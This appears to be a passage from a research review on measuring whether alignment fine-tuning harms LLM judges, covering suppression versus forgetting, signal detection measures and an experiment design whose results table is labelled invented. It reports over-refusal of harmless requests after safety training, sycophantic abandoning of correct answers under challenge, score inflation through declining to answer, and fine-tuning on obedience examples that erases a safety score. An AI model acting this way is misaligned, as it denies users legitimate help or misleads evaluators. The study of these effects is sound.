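A typical benchmark question has one right answer and comes without an author, a user's opinion or a rival answer in a more polished style. A model that has learned to be swayed by these features can therefore get the same score as before. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it rejects every wrong student answer to the problems it can solve, but afterwards it accepts a third of those wrong answers if the student sounds sure. Its mathematics score stays at 80 even though its grading now depends on how confident the student sounds.

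In an experiment by Blank and colleagues, preference training made OLMo 3 abandon more right answers when challenged, although it could still answer all of the questions correctly.

Capability and partiality can grow together. Yahia and colleagues measured both in OLMo 2 1B at 40 checkpoints from pretraining. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences correlated with how well it predicted the last word of a passage, at .84 to .90 depending on the test. Both rise early in pretraining, so one may not cause the other, but anyone who tracked only last-word prediction would have seen steady improvement and missed the growing preference for stereotypes.

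Benchmarks made to measure bias can also mislead. Yahia and colleagues also used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters tended strongly to pick particular answer letters, even after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers about evenly over the letters, so a model that always picks the same letter gets a bias score near zero and looks impartial, even though it hardly responds to the question.

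Truthfulness scores have a similar weakness. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" to TruthfulQA questions when unsure. The largest SFT model was truthful 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for GPT-3. But it was both truthful and informative only 21 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for GPT-3. The SFT model scored higher on truthfulness because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew more.

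Small amounts of fine-tuning can also change how a model weighs one person against another. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on choices from economic games and then asked it about self-driving cars that save the most lives. A version trained on self-interested choices became less willing to buy such a car if family members would be at risk, while one trained on moral choices treated all parties alike. Lu and colleagues looked for side effects with tests of bias, jailbreaks, excessive refusal and hallucination, none of which measures whether a model grades fairly.

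A lower benchmark score is equally weak evidence that a model has become a worse judge. InstructGPT's scores fell on reading and translation but rose on sentiment and entailment. A reasoning model that has learned to think briefly from training on DirectRefusal will do badly on competition mathematics, but it might still recognise a rude reply or an unsupported claim as well as before. The loss would matter more for a model that judges proofs, since checking a long argument takes some of the same skills as writing one, but its grading would still need to be tested separately.

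### Forgetting and suppression

A lower score can mean that training has erased an ability (forgetting) or that the model still has the ability but no longer applies it to the task (suppression). *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to tell these apart. The researchers trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

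To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved checkpoints on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be predicted from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would score near zero. The checkpoint from the point where accuracy had collapsed scored nearly 100 percent after retraining, and the one from the end of training on the new people scored 96 percent, so almost all of the apparent forgetting was suppression.

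Zheng and colleagues also tried several ways to prevent the collapse without storing old data. Keeping the lowest layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent. Other methods, including some based on merging weights or adjusting gradients, reached at most 22 percent, so a preservation method that works for one kind of loss may do little for another.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how suppression can arise and reverse itself. They pretrained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with group B's. The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

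In a simplified network that reproduces this pattern, each old fact has an internal representation h, which initially changes at the rate

dh/dt = −α · δ̄

where α is how much the facts' inputs have in common and δ̄ is the average error gradient on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them move together towards the new answers. The new answers then outscore the old ones, but the old facts keep their positions relative to each other, and undoing the shared shift makes them readable again. Separate changes to each fact also build up, and these cause the slow, lasting loss. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, the shared shift largely cancelled out and only the lasting loss remained.

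Training on near-identical refusals resembles the first case, because the new answers are concentrated in one place. Part of the safety tax from DirectRefusal could therefore be a reversible shift. This is a conjecture, because Palit and colleagues studied only factual recall. They restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing a single direction from each weight update. Someone could test the conjecture by removing the shared shift from a safety-trained model and rerunning the reasoning benchmarks.

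### What quick recovery proves

Recovery in the biography experiment was strong evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining examples could not teach the facts in the test. Recovery is weaker evidence for judging, because a grader applies general rules that examples can teach, as Laubrock's labelled articles did. Good results on new cases may therefore come from fresh learning. One safeguard is to give the same retraining to a checkpoint that never had the ability. If that checkpoint learns just as fast, the recovery does not show that anything survived.

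Recovery is stronger evidence that a model kept a capability when the treatment could not have taught the task. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a series of eight tasks and found that accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero, then rebounded during training on later ones. Recovery after removing a direction from the weight updates is similarly persuasive, since the removal adds no examples of the old task.

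The evidence from refusals is more ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues reduced the safety score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 100 percent to 0 with ten examples containing instructions to be absolutely obedient, then restored it to about 99 percent with ten refusals. Xie and colleagues raised the safety of s1.1 7B from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent with ten examples, and conclude that safety training activates knowledge the model already has. But a model can score well on harmful requests by refusing anything that sounds alarming, which takes little knowledge to learn. After training on ten examples, s1.1 also refused many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, answering only 30 to 52 percent of them, down from 100 percent.

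Failure to restore an ability through retraining does not prove it is gone, because the retraining may have been too short or its examples too different from the original task. Partial recovery is also ambiguous, since the 4 percent of answers that Zheng and colleagues could not recover may have been erased or may have needed more retraining.

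## Experimental designs that isolate the effect of training

A study of whether alignment fine-tuning harms judgement has to show what changed in the judge model and which training caused the change. Each step of a sound design rules out a particular false conclusion. Checking that the model is doing the task at all comes before measuring bias, because otherwise the measurement means little.

### The same lineage, items and prompt

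To isolate the effect of alignment fine-tuning, researchers need to compare checkpoints from one lineage, ideally only one training stage apart, on the same cases. If they compared a Llama base model with a Qwen assistant, they would attribute differences from pretraining to fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same questions with the options in the same order. They picked one wrong option at random for each question and used it in every misleading claim about that question. Matching the cases also makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

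Both checkpoints should receive the same plain prompt so that the chat template doesn't affect the main comparison. The chat format can be a separate condition, because people use the assistant that way. Yao and colleagues ran all 13 checkpoints in both formats. The template neither created nor removed the deference they were studying, but it accounted for part of the extra firmness of the Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants. If only the assistants had received a template, that part would have looked like an effect of training.

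### Reading the verdict

The log-odds of the permitted answers are a better measure than printed verdicts, provided the most probable answer is the one the model would write. Yao and colleagues checked this by letting each model continue writing. The letter it wrote matched the most probable one at least 98.5 percent of the time, except for two base models that sometimes wrote no letter. A judge that reasons before answering needs a different measure, such as the share of complete replies that reach each verdict.

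The main result should average over both orders of the answers, but the difference between the two orders is also worth reporting because users will encounter this bias.

A study should also record how much probability the model assigns outside the permitted answers, and count refusals in written replies separately for each kind of case. When Laubrock raised the minimum probability for the two answer words from 30 to 50 percent, only nine of the 18 authorship comparisons remained. The average drop in d′ was almost the same, at 0.31 instead of 0.34, but its confidence interval just included zero.

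### Competence before bias

Nik Khah and Bahreini warn that a model acquiring a bias can look identical to a model becoming competent. Suppose a base model chooses between two answers almost at random, so that neither quality nor length affects its choice. After SFT it compares the answers properly, but gives length a third as much weight as quality. Because the weight on length has risen from zero, SFT seems to have made an impartial judge partial, although the base model was barely judging the answers at all.

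A competence check with a pass mark fixed in advance, such as the scrambled-story check, prevents this mistake. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* used a similar check when it compared the base and instruct versions of two models as judges. Each judge scored texts on 24 criteria, and a separate model combined the scores to predict a real outcome: whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment, or whether readers upvoted a story. The real texts were mixed with 30 made of shuffled words. To pass, a judge had to score real texts above shuffled ones with an AUC of at least .80. The table gives AUCs for the base model and then the instruct model.

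| Judge | Task | Real against shuffled texts | Predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Papers | .99 → 1.00 | .52 → .58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Public comments | .78 → .94 | .55 → .68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stories | .94 → .99 | .56 → .54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Papers | .75 → 1.00 | .56 → .66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Public comments | .47 → .81 | .60 → .65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Stories | .63 → 1.00 | .56 → .64 |

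In the last column, the post-trained Gemma does better than the base version on all three tasks. Part of that gain is learning to act as a judge at all, since the base version failed the check every time, and the comparison cannot show how much. Writing better instructions for each judge did not solve the problem, since the gap between the Gemma versions remained between .06 and .10.

The Llama results show that passing such a check is not enough. The base model passed on papers and stories, but it gave only scores of 0 or 10. The instruct model gave a single score in 67 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the task. A judge that gives every real text a 10 and every shuffled text a 0 passes perfectly but cannot rank two real texts. The check therefore needs some cases about as hard as those in the study, and the judge's scores on real texts need to vary.

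If the base model fails, the researcher can start from the SFT checkpoint and measure what later stages add. The researcher can also ask a simpler question, such as which story is "better". Even the base models among the story judges could answer that.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers often use a strong assistant's verdicts as the reference, but the assistant may share the bias under study. Fine-tuning can then appear to improve a judge while making it less accurate. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs, and the assistant always picks the longer one. Before fine-tuning, the judge is right in 72 of those 80 pairs and in 18 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 90 percent and it agrees with the assistant in 74 pairs. After fine-tuning, the judge always picks the longer answer, so agreement rises to 100 percent while accuracy falls to 80 percent.

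Where possible, the right answer should come from a rule, a program or a known fact about how someone made the text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) avoids LLM judges for this reason and tests instruction following with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. Matters of taste have no such rule, so the best available reference is several human ratings per item, and disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can score.

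Changing one feature while keeping quality fixed can also be hard. Besides raising the sampling temperature, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried two ways to get stories that were less predictable but equally good. They first asked the writer model for an improbable story, but only 11 of 29 pairs differed in the intended direction. They then picked pairs of ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable stories in the blind reading got very low marks for coherence. Choosing the pairs with the widest gap in predictability also exaggerated the gap, which was .260 on the words used to choose the pairs and .176 on the rest of the same stories. The researchers therefore stopped before showing any of these pairs to a judge.

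### Moving the criterion without sensitivity

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test in which a rule computes every answer. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A whole number v describes the situation, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by t. The evidence in favour of the tool is how much closer to normal it brings the situation:

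ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

The right answer is "Yes" if ΔU, the amount by which a tool brings the humidity level v closer to zero, is positive. In a very dry room (v = −2), a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is 2, while an industrial dehumidifier removes 3, so ΔU is −3. In a dangerously wet room (v = 3), ΔU is −2 for the humidifier and 3 for the dehumidifier. Because each tool helps in one room and does harm in the other, knowing what the tools do is not enough to answer correctly. A classifier that saw only the wording of the questions performed at chance.

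Dong and colleagues fitted each model's answers with

P(Yes) = σ( a(ΔU − τ) )

where a is the model's sensitivity and τ its criterion. A positive τ means that the model is reluctant to say "Yes". Language models had classified the tools, and two of them were also among the 44 models tested. But a model from another developer mostly agreed with their classifications, and simulated errors made models look less reluctant, so errors of this kind cannot explain the reluctance the study found.

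Dong and colleagues could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, 18 of which were reluctant to use tools. To test whether some of them just preferred the word "No", they also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model reluctant to use tools should now say "Yes" more often, while one that prefers "No" will keep saying it. For four of the 16 models tested this way, the preference for "No" explained nearly all the apparent reluctance. A study of judges could likewise ask whether an answer is correct in one condition and whether it is wrong in another.

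The researchers then tried to change only the criterion. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated its "Yes" answers from its "No" answers, and added it to the activations to make "Yes" more likely. They then trained a copy of the model to imitate the altered model on 940 questions, and trained other copies on the correct answers. The table gives results on questions not used to train either kind of copy.

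| Model | a, start | a, imitation | a, correct answers | τ, start | τ, imitation | τ, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Imitation shifted the criterion substantially and raised accuracy by one to five points, with no statistically significant change in sensitivity. Imitating a model altered in a random direction shifted the criterion at most a fifth as much. Training on correct answers changed both the criterion and sensitivity, and raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

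The data do not establish whether sensitivity stayed the same for Qwen3 8B and Mistral. The researchers chose the strength of the alteration partly to limit changes in sensitivity. The experiment therefore shows that training can shift the criterion with little change in sensitivity, but not that ordinary alignment fine-tuning does so. All the models had already gone through post-training, so the study cannot show its effect.

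The copies trained by imitation also acted more readily on six other benchmarks, but their AUC stayed within .02 of its starting value on the five where the researchers could measure it. Accuracy rose where a model was initially too reluctant to act, but mostly fell or held steady where it was initially too ready. The same change in criterion can therefore look like an improvement on one benchmark and a loss of ability on another. The gain in sensitivity from training with correct answers did not carry over to the other benchmarks, so a test resembling the training data would have overstated it.

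Much of the change was a preference for the word "Yes". On the original questions, most of the change reversed direction when the question was reversed. But on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the two models tested this way changed more than copies trained only to favour "Yes", so that preference does not explain all of the effect.

### Manipulations that separate the explanations

A researcher can test a measure of the criterion by changing the stated share of flawed answers or the penalty for each kind of mistake. Cacioli notes that in signal detection theory, changing the payoffs moves the criterion without affecting sensitivity (d′), while degrading the material lowers sensitivity without moving the criterion. In Laubrock's study, verdicts varied enough for the criterion to move freely in 14 comparisons of stated shares. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, and d′ in only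 three. To check the measure of sensitivity, a researcher could simply delete random words from the answers given to a text judge. If the measured d′ hardly falls, the test is probably too crude to detect damage from training.

To test for poor calibration, the researcher rescales each checkpoint's log-odds using a separate set of labelled cases. If the trained judge then matches the earlier checkpoint, training changed only its confidence scale.

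Researchers can put labelled examples in the prompt to test whether the judge has connected the right features to the wrong answers. Laubrock used four sets of examples, took them from sources other than the text being judged, and varied the label of the last example because it can influence the answer. If the examples help the base and post-trained models equally, the wrong connection existed before post-training. In Laubrock's five comparisons, the base model gained reliably more in one, the post-trained model gained reliably more in another, and the other three showed no reliable difference.

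Probes, with the controls described earlier, test whether the judge still represents information that it does not use.

None of these manipulations identifies the cause of a change, because two public checkpoints can differ in data, training method and length of training at once. Only controlled runs that differ in one ingredient can show which of these mattered, and the control must be chosen carefully. In Laubrock's training experiment, the models trained only on ordinary conversations put between 65 and 76 percent of their probability on the two answer words, while those trained on authorship judgements put nearly all of it there. Comparing the two would have mixed the effect of learning the answer format with the effect of learning the judgement. Training on random labels was a better control because it taught only the format. Its criteria ranged from −1.10 to 2.33 across three random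 seeds, so a single run could have been badly misleading.

### Families, multiple tests and equivalence

Testing more texts makes the result for one model more precise, but it doesn't show how another model family will behave. Models of different sizes in the same family often share data and training methods, so their results are not independent. A general claim about post-training should therefore use the family as the unit of analysis. Laubrock found a p-value of .003 for the average decline when treating the 18 comparisons as nearly independent, and .012 when using one average per family.

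Running many tests makes false positives more likely. With 18 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 60 percent. The Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below .05/18, the next below .05/17, and so on until one fails. Six of Laubrock's 18 comparisons passed, all of them declines, including five on the textbook summaries. A study should fix its main comparisons in advance, because a correction cannot account for unreported tests.

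A nonsignificant result does not show that training is harmless. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough test will detect no difference. To show that two versions of a model are equivalent, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Both tests are significant at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin.

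*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses an equivalence margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026) allows a difference of 10 percentage points between the English and Korean versions of its puzzles, and finds all 12 models it analysed equivalent across the two languages, although four had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. For a judge that rejects people's work, 10 extra false alarms per hundred sound answers would matter a great deal.

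Showing that training has little or no average effect across model families takes more models than most studies include. If the effect varied between families as much as it did in the six families Laubrock tested, a six-family study that found an average change of exactly zero would only rule out average changes in d′ larger than about 0.18. Ruling out changes larger than 0.1 would take about 15 families.

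### A proposed experiment

An experiment could compare SFT, preference training and refusal training by giving each to copies of the same model. Every base model would first learn to label simple sums "sound" or "flawed", so that it can use the answer words, and then have to pass a competence check on real answers. Each kind of training would start from the resulting checkpoint, alongside its own control with the same number of steps and learning rate.

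| Training | Main run | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Helpful replies to requests | Ordinary documents of the same total length, in the chat layout |
| Preference training | DPO on raters' choices | The same pairs, with the preferred answer chosen at random |
| Refusal training | Refusals of harmful requests, help with harmless ones | The same refusals for an arbitrary harmless topic such as gardening, help with the rest |

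The controls separate the effect of the training content from the effect of further training in general. The gardening control also separates learning to refuse harmful requests from learning to refuse requests of any kind. One extra run could apply all three kinds of training in the usual order, since their effects may not be additive.

The test set could contain 1,000 short answers, each paired with one question it answers correctly and one it does not. For example, an answer arguing for Canberra is correct for "What is the capital of Australia?" but incorrect for "What is the largest city in Australia?" Because the same text appears in both cases, a model could not tell from style alone whether it was correct. Half of the questions would concern sensitive subjects such as poisons. A sentence expressing great confidence would appear in a random half of the correct cases and a random half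 of the incorrect ones.

The results in the next table are invented. Accuracy covers all 2,000 cases and counts a missing verdict as an error. d′, c and T come only from cases where the judge gave a verdict and the confident sentence was absent. T is the temperature that best calibrates the log-odds. The last column shows how much the confident sentence changes the log-odds of "flawed".

| Invented result | Accuracy | Verdicts given | d′ | c | T | Effect of confident sentence |
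|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 84% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lost sensitivity | 74% | 100% | 1.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Moved criterion | 74% | 100% | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Poor calibration | 84% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Added bias | 74% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Non-response | 74% | 88% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Four of the five faults reduce accuracy to the same 74 percent, and the fifth, poor calibration, does not reduce it. The other columns distinguish the faults. Pooling all the cases would give the biased judge a d′ of only 1.5, which looks like lost sensitivity, so the analysis has to separate cases with the confident sentence from those without it. The log-odds could show whether the judge that refuses still ranks the unanswered cases correctly.

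Real results would probably show several faults at once. If training made the log-odds more extreme as well as adding a bias, the effect of the confident sentence should be divided by T before it is compared with the control's. A fault that appears equally in the main run and its control comes from further training in general. If preference training adds a bias towards confident answers and training on random preferences does not, the bias comes from the raters' choices.

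A fall in d′ would need further tests, because the judge could have lost information or could be misusing it. If a few labelled examples restore d′, that would suggest the judge was connecting features to the wrong answers. If the examples don't help but a probe still separates sound from flawed cases as well as before, the information is probably present but unused. If the probe fails too, it becomes more likely that the information was lost.

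With three random seeds, the main runs and controls total 18 per family, or 108 for six families and 270 for 15. Training only a small set of added weights would make these runs much cheaper. But Laubrock's SFT used this method, with far less data, and did not reproduce the decline seen in the official model. At least some of the runs would therefore have to update all the weights and use as much data as developers do.
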